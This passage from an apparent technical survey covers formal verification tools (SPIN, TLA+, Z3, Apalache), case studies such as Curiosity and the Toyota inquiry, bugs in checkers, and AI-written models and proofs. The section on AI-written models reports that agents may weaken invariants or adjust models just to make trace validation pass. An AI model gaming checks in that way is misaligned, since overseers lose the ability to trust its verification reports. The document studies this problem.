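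They first simplified or removed 12 of the inputs. For example, the airspeed had 513 possible values, but the mode logic only compared it with two limits, so three values were enough: below both limits, between them, and above both. Partial-order reduction could not help because the model had only one process and therefore no interleavings. There were still too many states to search exhaustively, so they used bitstate hashing with 32 hash functions.

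This partial search still found errors. SPIN's syntax check had already revealed two undeclared names, although the developers had inspected the specification by hand several times. The search also reported a mode change that could never happen, and it found violations of two invariants:

- In approach mode, the aircraft must follow one of two permitted types of navigation signal. If the signal changed to a third type, the approach mode remained active, because the specification's definition of a "navigation source change" did not include this case. Adding the case to the definition would correct the error.
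- The altitude-select mode must be active exactly when the corresponding submode is active. If the pilot pressed the altitude switch at the same moment as the system began to capture a selected altitude, the two reactions interfered and the modes no longer matched. Naydich and Nowakowski saw no obvious correction and left the decision to the designers.

The search was partial, so it cannot show that the other invariants hold. Naydich and Nowakowski proposed trying symbolic model checking, which represents large sets of states with formulas instead of storing each state. A later project used this approach for a typical flight guidance system, starting from several hundred written requirements and using the symbolic model checker NuSMV and the theorem prover PVS.

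### Repeated checks for the Curiosity rover

The rover Curiosity landed on Mars in August 2012 with software that ran 120 tasks in parallel. JPL's software team used SPIN to check several critical parts, including the file system and the algorithm that decides which of the rover's two computers takes control at start-up. The team used Modex to extract models automatically from small pieces of C code, and modelled larger parts by hand. The largest was a data-management module with about 45,000 lines of C, which the team reduced to about 1,600 lines of Promela, working closely with the module's designer.

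In most cases, SPIN found subtle concurrency errors, which the team could correct before launch. The file-system checks became part of the routine tests after every change to the code and often revealed new mistakes. Repeating the checks addresses the problem that Remote Agent had exposed, where a single check came too early to cover the faulty code. But someone also has to update a hand-built model when the program changes. One line of the data-management model stood for about 28 lines of C, so many changes to the program would not have appeared in the model.

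Curiosity's successful landing does not show how much SPIN contributed, because the team also ran four other analysis tools on the code every night and held 145 code reviews. The reviews dealt with about 10,000 comments from people and 30,000 from tools, and some 84 percent of these led to changes. A second computer was on standby during the landing with a simpler version of the landing software, but it was not needed.

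### The Toyota inquiry

In 2010, NASA used SPIN to help investigate drivers' reports of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, had asked NASA whether the electronic throttle control could be the cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) concentrated on the 2005 Camry, whose engine software had more than 280,000 lines of code. The investigators also used other code analysis tools, simulations and tests on real cars.

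Ideally, they would have modelled the entire throttle control and checked that the throttle is never wide open unless the driver has fully pressed the accelerator pedal. Such a model also needs a realistic description of the car, which supplies the software's many inputs. Toyota had no suitable simulation, NASA explains, and the investigators did not have time to build one. They therefore made six smaller models of the parts that seemed most likely to cause unintended acceleration:

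| Part | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of shared data by blocking interrupts | Can two tasks enter the same protected code at once? | No |
| Circuit that drives the throttle motor | Can the throttle stay wide open for ever without a command? | No |
| Gear and brake-light inputs | Can the stored value differ from the switch for ever? | No |
| Sensor inputs | Can the software confuse 10-bit and 12-bit readings? | Yes, if tasks run late |
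| Signals that control the motor's power | Can they form an invalid combination? | Yes, if tasks run late |
| Learning of the pedal's released position | Can a released pedal appear to be pressed? | Inconclusive |

The possible errors involving late tasks could occur only with delays that the investigators considered unrealistic, and they could not link any of these errors to unintended acceleration. SPIN could not show whether the delays were realistic, because it models the order of steps but not how long they take. Toyota's engineers said that a mix-up between sensor readings would be harmless.

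The pedal model shows why the investigators needed a description of the whole car. The software learns the sensor voltage for a released pedal. If this voltage changes too much at once, the software stops learning and keeps the old value. In one of NASA's examples, a change of 0.2 volts makes a released pedal appear pressed by five degrees, about 13 percent of its range. The property could therefore fail in the model. But the most accurate version of the model, which included Toyota's source code, needed realistic sequences of values for about 35 inputs. The investigators could only approximate these sequences, so they rated the result inconclusive and used it to design tests on vehicle hardware.

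The positive results are also narrower than they may appear. NASA's claim about the motor circuit, as worded, rules out only a throttle that eventually stays wide open forever when the inputs do not demand it. A throttle that opened by itself for a minute and then closed would satisfy the claim, although it could cause an accident. The result about shared data covers only the code that uses this protection.

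The inquiry as a whole found no electronic or software cause for the large throttle openings that drivers had reported, but NASA states that this lack of proof does not rule one out. A main-processor malfunction that the monitoring system fails to detect remained a theoretical possibility. A software expert who later examined the 2005 Camry's code for people suing Toyota, however, concluded that it contained errors that could cause unintended acceleration and that its safeguards were defective. The six SPIN models covered too little of the software to show which conclusion is right.

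### Industrial controllers, trains and automated vehicles

Comparable reports for Z3 and TLA+ in control software are harder to find, partly because engineers often combine them with other tools. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, runs much of its plant with programmable logic controllers, which are industrial computers that repeatedly read their inputs, execute a program and set their outputs. CERN's tool PLCverif translates these programs into models and can pass them to several verification engines. Its early applications relied on NuSMV, which does not use Z3. A later engine, Theta, uses an SMT solver, traditionally Z3. CERN's experience is therefore stronger evidence for model checking of industrial controllers in general than for Z3.

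Railways have some of the longest experience with formal verification, but again much of it is with tools other than SPIN, Z3 and TLA+. The developers of the driverless Paris metro line 14, which opened in 1998, used the B method. They refined a specification step by step into about 86,000 lines of Ada and proved each step. The 25 safety properties in *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* are a more recent example.

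The chip manufacturer NVIDIA uses SPARK for some of its security-critical firmware. In a trial that began in 2018, a small team converted most of the code of two low-level applications from C to SPARK in about three months. AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, published this account. SPARK's verifier can use several solvers, so the trial does not show how many proofs depended on Z3.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology compared several methods on the software that makes lane-change decisions in an automated vehicle. They used TLA+ for model checking, SPARK for proofs about code, and Supremica, which can also construct controllers from specifications. They concluded that engineers need more than one formal method, and that choosing the right level of detail for the models is difficult. Like Remote Agent, the software consisted of explicit rules.

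The best-known figures for TLA+ come from cloud computing. Engineers at Amazon used TLC to find a design error in the DynamoDB database that could cause data loss after a particular sequence of failures and recoveries. The shortest run that led to the error had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it. A controller with a backup faces similar combinations of failures and delayed messages, but the example doesn't cover sensors, timing or physical plant.

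### Selection, comparison and missed errors

A team that spends three months on a model and finds nothing interesting may never publish a report, so readers cannot tell from the published cases how often the effort produces useful results. The Toyota inquiry is less affected by this bias because a government agency commissioned it and expected a report whatever the result. It is also the case in which SPIN's results were least conclusive.

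Several of these reports come from the same small group of specialists. Holzmann, who created SPIN, worked on Curiosity and the Toyota inquiry and co-wrote the planning study. Michael Lowry worked on both the Remote Agent analysis and the Toyota inquiry. Their work shows what experts can achieve with SPIN, but an ordinary engineering team might build a less suitable model or need much longer.

None of the SPIN reports has a control group. To measure the benefit for Remote Agent, a second team would have had to spend the same 13 weeks reviewing or testing the same 3,000 lines of Lisp. Without this comparison, the claim that the errors would probably have gone undetected rests on the developers' judgement. The flight provides some independent support for it, because hundreds of hours of testing missed an error of a kind that SPIN had found in seconds once a model existed. However, this is only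 one error, and the tests did not systematically vary the order of the tasks.

Case reports also rarely include the number of errors a tool missed. In Remote Agent, the one error found later was outside the model, and nobody knows how many others the informal simplifications hid. Researchers can measure the proportion of missed errors only if they already know which errors are there, for instance because they inserted them deliberately, as Konnov and colleagues did with Safra's algorithm.

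## Tests of the tools, their speed and their wrong verdicts

Problems with known errors allow a more direct comparison of tools than case reports do. One is an algorithm for a two-sided queue, a list in which concurrent tasks can add and remove items at both ends. It uses an instruction called DCAS (double compare-and-swap), which compares two memory locations with expected values and, if both match, overwrites both in a single step. Detlefs and colleagues published the algorithm in 2000 with a four-page summary of a correctness proof, but the algorithm later turned out to be wrong.

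### One flawed queue and three tools

| Tool | Task | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem prover PVS | Prove the original algorithm, then a corrected one | Several months each |
| TLC | Find an error in the original | Under two days |
| SPIN with the extractor Modex | Find an error in the original | 12 seconds |

The times don't give a fair ranking of the tools because the attempts had different starting points. A master's student using the theorem prover wanted to formalise the published proof and discovered that both the proof and the algorithm were flawed. The flaw was public knowledge by the time the other two attempts began. In *Checking a Multithreaded Algorithm with +CAL*, Lamport (2006) says he knew at the start that the algorithm had a bug, probably a violation of a safety property.

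The comparison was also unequal, because a search can stop at the first error, whereas a proof of the corrected algorithm has to cover every run. If SPIN had found no error, its result would have covered only the case where one task adds ten numbers and another removes them.

The reported times also measure different things. SPIN's 12 seconds are computing time, almost all of it spent extracting the model and compiling the verifier. The search took 0.02 seconds. The 12 seconds exclude the time a person needed to write the test program. Lamport's figure is working time, which he estimated at probably less than 10 hours. TLC's decisive search took about 20 seconds.

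Lamport spent much of his effort stating the right property. An early search ran for 17 minutes and found nothing, because its checks could not detect a task that wrongly reports the queue as empty. Lamport had tried to include such a check, got it wrong and removed it. With new assertions, TLC found this error. A second error lets tasks remove the same item twice. TLC found it in a few hours, because Lamport had by then read a description of it and could simplify the model accordingly. One search of the more detailed model ran for over a month before finding it.

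SPIN may not have found the same error as the other tools. Its test program used only the right-hand end of the queue, while both errors that Lamport describes involve operations at both ends. TLC examines short runs first, and Lamport reports no error involving only one end, so the SPIN result may come from a difference between the models or their test code.

### SPIN, TLC and CBMC on one laptop

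*Applications and Limitations of the SPIN model checker* (Radziwiłowicz, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared SPIN, TLC and CBMC under more equal conditions. All three ran on the same laptop, with limits of two minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory, and the times are averages of five runs. CBMC checks C programs directly. It unrolls each loop a limited number of times and passes the program and the negated property to a Boolean solver, so it is closer to bounded checking with Z3 than to SPIN.

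Most tests used a lock that admits only one task at a time to a protected piece of code. SPIN normally interleaves single statements, so Radziwiłowicz also wrote a version that groups statements into larger steps, closer to those of the TLA+ specification. The SPIN times below are for its standard storage method with partial-order reduction and depth-first search:

| Problem | SPIN | Other tool |
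|---|---|---|
| Lock with six tasks, safety, grouped statements | 1.04 s | TLC: 11.6 s |
| Lock with six tasks, safety, single statements | 8.45 s | TLC: 11.6 s (same specification) |
| Lock with six tasks, liveness, grouped statements | 4.56 s | TLC: 124.2 s |
| Lock with four tasks, C code | 0.01 s | CBMC: 43.72 s |
| Binary search in a sorted array of five numbers, C code | 23.70 s | CBMC: 0.04 s |

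SPIN was faster than TLC although it visited more states. With single statements, it visited 18.8 million, compared with TLC's 315,222. TLC can catch up through symmetry reduction, which treats states as equal if they differ only in which of several identical tasks is doing what. This left 2,809 states and cut TLC's time to 2 seconds. But symmetry reduction can also make checking slower. For a server that grants locks to seven clients, it increased the time from 4.4 to 12 seconds, even though it reduced the states from 222,417 to 333.

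The two results for CBMC show how much its speed depends on the problem. In the binary search, SPIN had to try each combination of array values separately, while CBMC could handle many of them at once. The lock was difficult because of its interleavings, which make CBMC's formulas very large. A controller with many sensor values and one task is closer to the binary search, and one with several tasks that share a few flags is closer to the lock. However, these are only a few small problems, and the times are for completing a search, so they are a poor guide to how soon a tool would find an error.

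SPIN's fastest run on the binary search took 8.3 seconds, but it visited only 27.9 million of the 54.3 million states. It used hash-compact storage, which keeps only a short code for each state and, like bitstate hashing, can skip new states because of collisions. Radziwiłowicz attributes the missing states to such collisions. SPIN did not finish the lock's safety check within two minutes when it combined partial-order reduction, bitstate hashing and breadth-first search, and Radziwiłowicz suspects a bug in SPIN.

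### Random specifications for TLC and Apalache

To find bugs that produce wrong verdicts, a tester needs to know the right verdict, which is hard to determine for a specification that nobody has analysed. Differential testing avoids this problem by giving the same input to two independent tools. If TLC reports that an invariant holds and Apalache reports a violation, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can investigate which.

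The TLA+ Foundation supported FuzzTLA, a project that does this on a large scale. FuzzTLA turns random bytes into TLA+ specifications, runs both checkers on them and compares the verdicts (Konnov, 2026, *Who checks the model checkers?*). After every thousand specifications, it selects the most useful ones and alters them to produce new tests. It can also test a checker without a second one, either by rewriting a specification into an equivalent one, which should receive the same verdict, or by building a specification from a random graph, so that it can predict which invariants should fail.

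In more than 90 campaigns, FuzzTLA tried about 20 million specifications:

| Tool | Findings | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Apalache | 57 | 17 |
| TLC | 26 | 4 |
| Manyan, a new alternative to TLC | 21 | 1 |
| TLA+ parser and additional modules | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 110 | 22 |

The other 88 findings include poor performance and wrong error codes.

One of Apalache's errors was in dividing negative whole numbers. TLC and SMT solvers round −7 ÷ 2 down from −3.5 to −4, but Scala, the language in which Apalache is written, rounds towards zero and gives −3. Apalache simplifies expressions that contain only constants before it passes a specification to Z3, and it used Scala's division for this. If a specification had defined a temperature correction as −7 ÷ 2 and required it to be at least −3, Apalache would have replaced the division with −3 and found no violation, even though the correct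 value in TLA+ is −4. If the −7 had come from a variable, Z3 would have done the division and obtained −4. Konnov warns that anyone who combines verification tools has to look for such differences in meaning.

Another error could make Apalache ignore starting states. If a specification assigns a reading to every connected sensor and no sensor is connected, there is exactly one possible assignment, the empty one. Apalache instead treated the set of assignments as having no members, removed the starting states that depended on it and so missed violations.

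Temporal operators also caused errors in both checkers. *The current state of TLA⁺ development* (2025) reports that Apalache handles only some liveness properties, and FuzzTLA found formulas that Apalache or TLC treated incorrectly. Konnov remarks that nobody would write these formulas by hand, although an automatic translator might produce them.

### From bug counts to specifications written by people

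Dividing 22 by 20 million does not give an error rate, because the 22 are distinct findings and many random specifications may trigger the same one. Random specifications also contain unusual combinations of operators far more often than a description of a valve controller does. The counts of 17 errors in Apalache and 4 in TLC do not prove that Apalache is four times less reliable. Donaldson (2026) points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that the number of bugs a random test finds depends as much on the tested program, including how thoroughly others have tested it, as on the quality of the test. The summary figures for FuzzTLA do not separate false alarms, which take up an engineer's time, from missed violations, which can lead to a false proof.

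The counts do show that both checkers contained errors that ordinary use had not revealed. Such errors can last for years. Markus Kuppe announced in *Possible TLC soundness bug when checking temporal properties* that TLC had had a soundness bug in its checking of temporal properties since at least 2009. A concurrency error in TLC caused the bug, which could occur only when TLC ran with several parallel workers. Kuppe thought users were very unlikely to encounter it, but recommended using a single worker to check temporal properties until a fix was ready.

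Specialists disagree about how much such bugs matter. At a 2025 seminar that Christakis, Donaldson and colleagues describe in *Testing Program Analyzers and Verifiers*, John Regehr argued that testing verifiers is worthwhile and Donaldson argued the opposite. Donaldson has since written that there is a strong case for treating such tools as critical software, but he remains unconvinced that their bugs are very dangerous in practice. Neither FuzzTLA nor the seminar report describes an accident caused by a checker's wrong verdict. An engineer can reduce the risk with little effort by running both TLC and Apalache on the same specification, although this does not reveal errors that the two tools share.

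### Wrong answers from Z3

Apalache and many program verifiers depend on Z3, so an error in Z3 can affect all of them. Researchers have tested Z3 intensively with fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. *Once4All* (2025) reports 45 bugs in Z3 and the solver cvc5, of which the developers confirmed 43. Four were soundness bugs, three of them in Z3. Three of the Z3 bugs had gone undetected for more than six years. The seminar report describes DIVER, a tool that makes random changes to a formula with a known solution. It found 25 new bugs in Z3, cvc5 and a third solver, dReal.

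*Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) describes a six-month campaign that produced 20 bug reports for Z3. In one case, a formula combined whole-number arithmetic with a cosine, and Z3 returned `sat` with values that did not satisfy it. An engineer could have caught the error by substituting the values into the formula. Z3's developers soon corrected it. A wrong `unsat`, which would falsely confirm a safety property, is harder to detect because it comes with no values to check.

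Such formulas are rare in control logic, and users of SMT-based verifiers more often report losing a valid proof than obtaining a false one. Donaldson cites Amazon Web Services, where Dafny code that had passed verification stopped passing after small, apparently unrelated edits. Engineers working on Amazon's authorisation software reported that this delayed deployments. A lost proof does not make a controller unsafe, but it can lead a team to stop rerunning the check after each change.

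### Certificates for "unsatisfiable"

One protection against a wrong `unsat` is to require a proof of it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes an extension of Z3 that writes a certificate with each `unsat` answer. The certificate is a sequence of small steps, each with a justification, that ends in a contradiction. A separate, formally verified program checks the steps.

For linear arithmetic, the justification is a list of numbers. Suppose two pumps draw x amperes each and a heater draws y amperes, and a fuse limits the total:

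1. 2x + y ≤ 10
2. x ≥ 4
3. y ≥ 3

No values satisfy all three conditions. The certificate can show this with the coefficients 1, 2 and 1. The checker multiplies the second condition by 2 and adds the third, which gives 2x + y ≥ 11 and contradicts the first. Z3 may have searched for a long time to find these coefficients, but the checker only has to multiply and add, so it can be much simpler than Z3. If a bug in Z3's search produces a false proof, the checker will catch it.

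Other kinds of steps cover Boolean reasoning, equalities, rounding to whole numbers and particular cases of quantified statements. When Z3 cannot yet justify a step, it marks a hole in the certificate, and the checker rejects any certificate with a hole, even if the `unsat` is correct. The checker also accepts only the part of SMT-LIB produced by Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, so it would need further work to serve every tool that uses Z3.

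The checker can be faulty too. *Keel* (2026) compares two certificate checkers for small programs that users load into an operating system's core. One, Keel, has a formal proof of soundness. The researchers gave both about 64 million deliberately altered certificates. They found five numbered bugs in the unproved checker, including two that no other method had revealed, and some further failures. Keel did not crash, hang or leak memory on any of the certificates.

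A certificate confirms only that Z3's answer is correct for the formula it received. It would not have exposed Apalache's division error, because Apalache put the wrong number into the formula before passing it to Z3.

### Qualifying TLC for use in cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for the electronics and software of road vehicles, requires car manufacturers to assess each of their software tools in two steps. They first ask whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related system or leave one undetected. If it could, they estimate how likely other measures, such as later tests, are to reveal the malfunction. Such a tool needs qualification unless they have high confidence that these measures would reveal it.

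Qualification means collecting evidence that the tool is reliable enough for the intended use. Manufacturers can draw on earlier experience with the tool, an assessment of how its developers work, or systematic tests, and the standard expects stronger evidence for more dangerous vehicle functions. For a model checker, the main concern is that it reports no error when there is one. The evidence applies to a particular version, used in a particular way. (Separate standards deal with components that learn from data.)

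NVIDIA qualified TLC with a test suite, whose public release Kuppe announced in September 2025 in *TLA+ Validation Test Suite Now Available*. According to the suite's documentation, *Validation Test Suite for TLA+* (tlaplus, 2025), NVIDIA first defined a restricted part of TLA+ for safety-critical work. The suite combines more than 100 language features in pairs and generates a small specification for each sensible combination. It compares results for equivalent specifications, and TLC's results with Apalache's. Further tests compare runs with and without symmetry reduction, vary the number of parallel workers, and check that TLC reports a problem when it runs out of resources.

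The *Test Specification and Execution Report* for TLC 1.7.4 lists 36,395 tests, of which 90 failed. The suite requires a written explanation for each failure, but an explanation does not correct the fault, so engineers still have to avoid the affected constructs or show that the failure is harmless. The report for version 1.7.2 lists 54,591 tests, also with 90 failures. Most of the additional tests repeat the same combinations with a third setting for the number of workers.

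Testing features in pairs can miss an error that needs three of them together, and repeating a test with two workers can miss a concurrency error like the one in TLC's temporal checking. FuzzTLA revealed four incorrect TLC verdicts after NVIDIA had released its suite, although some may lie outside the restricted language that NVIDIA uses.

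## Whether the checked model matches the running code

Even a checker with no bugs proves properties only of the model it receives. With SPIN and TLA+, an engineer usually writes that model separately from the program, so the two may differ.

Raft is a protocol that lets a group of servers agree on one sequence of commands. It has a TLA+ specification and a detailed guide for programmers. Yet Lim reports in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* that the testing company Antithesis found bugs that violated the protocol's main safety property in every Raft implementation it had tested. Antithesis sells the testing service it used, so it has an interest in such findings.

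Engineers can narrow the gap in four ways:

| Method | What a positive result covers |
|---|---|
| Careful abstraction by hand | The program, if the engineer's reasons for each simplification are right |
| Automatic extraction of a model | The translated code, if the translation and the user's simplifications are right |
| Trace validation | The runs that someone recorded |
| Direct proof about source or compiled code | Every run of that code, under stated assumptions about what lies outside it |

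### A hidden error and a false alarm

Suppose a furnace must never have its burner on while its door is unlocked. Two tasks share three variables, all false at the start:

```
/* burner task */            /* door task */
if (!door_request)           door_request = true;
    burner = true;           burner = false;
                             door_unlocked = true;
```

A modeller might describe the burner task as one step: "if nobody has asked to open the door, light the burner". This step can come before, between or after the door task's three steps. That gives four orders, and the property holds in all of them. In the real program, however, the test and the ignition are separate steps, which allows this run:

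1. The burner task finds no request.
2. The door task records a request, switches the burner off and unlocks the door.
3. The burner task lights the burner.

The model does not contain this run, so SPIN would correctly report that the model is safe.

Programmers of real systems split steps in the same way to save time. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes a case in ZooKeeper, a coordination service for distributed programs. One indivisible step of its protocol is several concurrent operations in the code, so a model of the protocol alone cannot expose errors that arise between them. After inspecting the TLA+ specifications of other systems, including MongoDB and etcd, the researchers concluded that such gaps are common.

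A model that allows more behaviour than the program is sound but can raise false alarms. Suppose the furnace runs a fan for 30 seconds before it lights the burner, and the program counts the seconds. An engineer wants to prove that the burner stays off for at least the first ten seconds. To reduce the number of states, the model replaces the counter with one true-or-false statement, "the count has reached 30". Whenever the program adds one to a count below 30, the model allows the statement to become true or stay false.

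The model therefore contains a run in which the statement becomes true after one second, and the checker reports that the burner lights too early. The engineer can replay the run in the program, where the count is only 1, and see that this is a false alarm. Restoring the counter removes the alarm but requires 31 values instead of two.

An engineer who simplifies by hand would have to show that every step of the code has a counterpart in the model to rule out hidden errors. Merz, in *Trace Validation for TLA+*, calls such formal proofs "tedious, if possible at all" for distributed programs, because the code and the specification differ so much in detail and step size. Most teams therefore rely on judgement, as the researchers who modelled Remote Agent did.

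### Extracting the model from the code

An extraction tool derives the model from the program, so a team can produce a new model whenever the code changes. Modex does this for C. It keeps the program's branches and loops as Promela control flow and can copy the statements into the model as embedded C. The user can write a table of rules that replace or remove statements. One rule might delete calls that only print messages, and another might replace a sensor reading with a nondeterministic choice between ok, high and critical. The user also describes the environment that calls the code.

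The first version of Java PathFinder translated Java programs into Promela so that SPIN could search the interleavings of Java threads. The translator could handle only what Promela could express, which excluded floating-point numbers. Later versions replaced the translator with a special Java virtual machine that executes the compiled program itself, stores the states it reaches, and goes back to try other interleavings.

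Extraction removes the copying errors a person might make, but the resulting model depends on the translation rules. In Modex, a user's rule can delete the statement that contains the error. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains how developers can make a translator more trustworthy by defining the exact meaning of the source language and proving that the translation of each construct preserves it. The result then extends to whole programs by induction on their structure. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, did this for their translation into machine code.

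Differential testing of the program against an executable version of the model takes less work. It does not prove the two equivalent, but when it reveals a faulty translation rule, correcting that rule fixes every model that uses it.

### Comparing recorded runs with the specification

Trace validation leaves the specification and the program separate and tests whether they agree. MongoDB describes how its engineers compared the company's C++ database server with a TLA+ specification. They ran randomised tests of the server, collected logs of the runs and translated the logs for comparison with the specification. A checker such as TLC can then search for a run of the specification that fits each log. For log entries e₀, …, eₙ, it needs states s₀, …, sₙ such that:

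- Init(s₀) is true.
- Each step from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ is permitted by the specification.
- Each state sᵢ agrees with the log entry eᵢ.

In the repaired pair of controllers, the backup opens a relay before it takes command of the valve. Suppose the backup logs its mode at the start and after each action, while the primary does nothing. The log "standby, standby, cutoff, cutoff, command" fits the specification, because the backup produces these modes when it checks twice, opens the relay and then takes command. The log "standby, standby, command" does not fit, because no action leads directly from standby to command. The machine may still be running the old program without the relay, or there may be an error in the specification or the logging.

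These logs do not record how many heartbeats are in the channel, so many runs of the specification may fit the same log. TLC needs to find only one, so the search order matters. A depth-first search can follow one candidate to the end, while a breadth-first search has to extend all the candidates together. The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is a Microsoft platform for running trusted services in the cloud. Metadata's *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2025) reports that checking one CCF log took less than a second with depth-first search and an hour with breadth-first search.

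Kuppe reports in *Trace Validation* that the method found two significant data-loss problems in CCF, but stresses that it is not exhaustive. It covers only the recorded runs, so its value depends on how varied they are. Specialists first applied it to one part of CCF, and the project's own engineers then repeated the process for another part with little help, in about one engineer-week.

Tests may never produce the combination of events that exposes a mismatch, so the monitoring company Datadog also checks its systems while they run. *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026) reports that these checks found a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed. Finding a mismatch while a furnace is operating is late, but it can still happen before an accident, because a program may depart from its specification many times without causing harm.

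As well as checking the specification against the logs, the designer needs to prove that it is safe, because a specification that permitted every step would accept every log. The safety proof fails if the specification permits a dangerous run, while trace validation fails if the specification forbids something the program did in a logged run.

### When AI writes the model

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on the programming assistant Claude Code at Anthropic, described an experiment with the company's Opus 5.5 model. According to Tolmach and Klaus, he had the model formalise the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in the proof language Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions.

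Some readers concluded that verification now required only a prompt, while others objected that nobody knew what such proofs verified. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, accept that the bugs were real and call the method excellent for finding more. But they point out that a checked proof establishes only that a theorem follows from a particular model and its assumptions. If an AI system writes the model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, the proof can still pass when both are wrong. Wayne also warned at the time that a correct design does not guarantee correct code.

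A poor model can still help to find bugs, because a programmer can confirm each reported bug in the code. But if the AI system finds no bugs, that result is only as reliable as the model. In benchmarks, AI-written models often appear unfaithful to the code. Researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of the Raft implementation in etcd, a database that stores settings for large computer systems. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus report that specifications from leading AI models scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but only around 46 percent for agreement with the code.

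*Specula* (2026) identifies several reasons why a model written by an AI agent may not match the code. Agents invent paths through the program, oversimplify its concurrency, and fall back on specifications from their training data. For a well-known protocol, they tend to choose textbook invariants even where the programmers deliberately departed from the textbook. Trace validation can also encourage mistakes, because an agent trying to match the logs may weaken the invariants or adjust the model just to make it fit.

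The property can also be formalized incorrectly. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI system had to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system declared x to be a natural number. Because no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the assumption was impossible and the false statement became provable.

Errors of this kind also affect the benchmarks researchers use to judge AI systems. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined a Lean benchmark for programs with proofs and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. An AI system can fully satisfy a wrong specification and still produce a program that does the wrong thing.

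### Two production Raft libraries

Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (November 2026) applies AI-written models, trace validation and proof to two widely used Raft libraries, one from etcd and one from HashiCorp. Rohan Padhye and Wayne, who both work for Antithesis, published the study, which promotes the company's testing service. They have released the models and proofs.

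Claude Fable 5.2 derived the TLA+ models from the libraries' code. People reviewed the safety properties and decided which features to include and which scenarios to check. The etcd project already had a TLA+ model for trace validation, but it was out of date.

The team alternated between model checking, tests of the real libraries and attempts at proof. Each of these exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. The team corrected the bugs and refined the models until the proofs succeeded and every recorded test run was a behaviour of the corresponding model. The proofs cover the core safety properties of Raft, including these three:

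- **Election Safety:** at most one server becomes leader in each term, the period that follows an election.
- **Leader Completeness:** once the group has committed a command, every later leader has it.
- **State-Machine Safety:** no two servers execute different commands at the same position in the sequence.

Election Safety resembles the requirement that two controllers never command a valve at the same time, so the method could also work for redundant controllers.

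The study's conclusion applies only to the designs of the two libraries, with the necessary fixes and workarounds, and to the features in the models. The etcd model includes changes to the group's membership, which the HashiCorp model leaves out. Padhye and Wayne state that nobody can yet prove such properties of production systems directly from machine instructions, or even from the exact meaning of the programming language. The proofs cover every run of the models, but the evidence that the code follows the models comes only from the test runs. An untested sequence of failures could still make a library do something its model forbids.

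### Proofs about the code itself

Verifiers such as SPARK and Dafny avoid this weakness by proving properties of the source code. Such proofs can reveal errors that a design-level proof misses. Category Labs, which is verifying the C++ implementation of the Monad blockchain, describes errors that its design proof could miss where the code had diverged from the model. In another part of the software, a proof about the code exposed undefined behaviour (an operation for which the C++ standard prescribes no result) that an ordinary code review by Claude had missed.

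Even a proof about source code depends on the compiler and any unverified software around the code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs, including some that could crash servers (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*).

A proof about compiled code removes the need to assume that the compiler is correct. Such proofs used to require too much work for most software, but in autumn 2026 two AI companies published large examples. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. The proofs are written in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, and cover code compiled for RISC-V processors.

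The researchers started from the libraries' fuzz tests, small programs that pass arbitrary data to a library. A fuzzer runs these programs on many inputs. The new theorems state that each program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers 239 test programs, not every use of the libraries. For the heater, a theorem of this kind would rule out "shutdown, on" only if the test program contained an assertion that the element is off in shutdown mode.

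The proofs are about 180 million lines long. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove properties of the messaging app Signal's encryption library in Lean, working from the library's machine code for 64-bit ARM processors. These properties include that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. The proofs cover a test program for conversations between two people rather than the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal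 Harness*, 2026).

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read because Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted them. The result still depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. That is a lot to review, and one mistake in those lines could invalidate the result.

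In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) welcomes proofs about compiled code because they no longer depend on the compiler, but considers the remaining trusted part "still huge". That part includes the description of the processor and, for the Anthropic proofs, the description of the Linux environment. Keles wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties instead.

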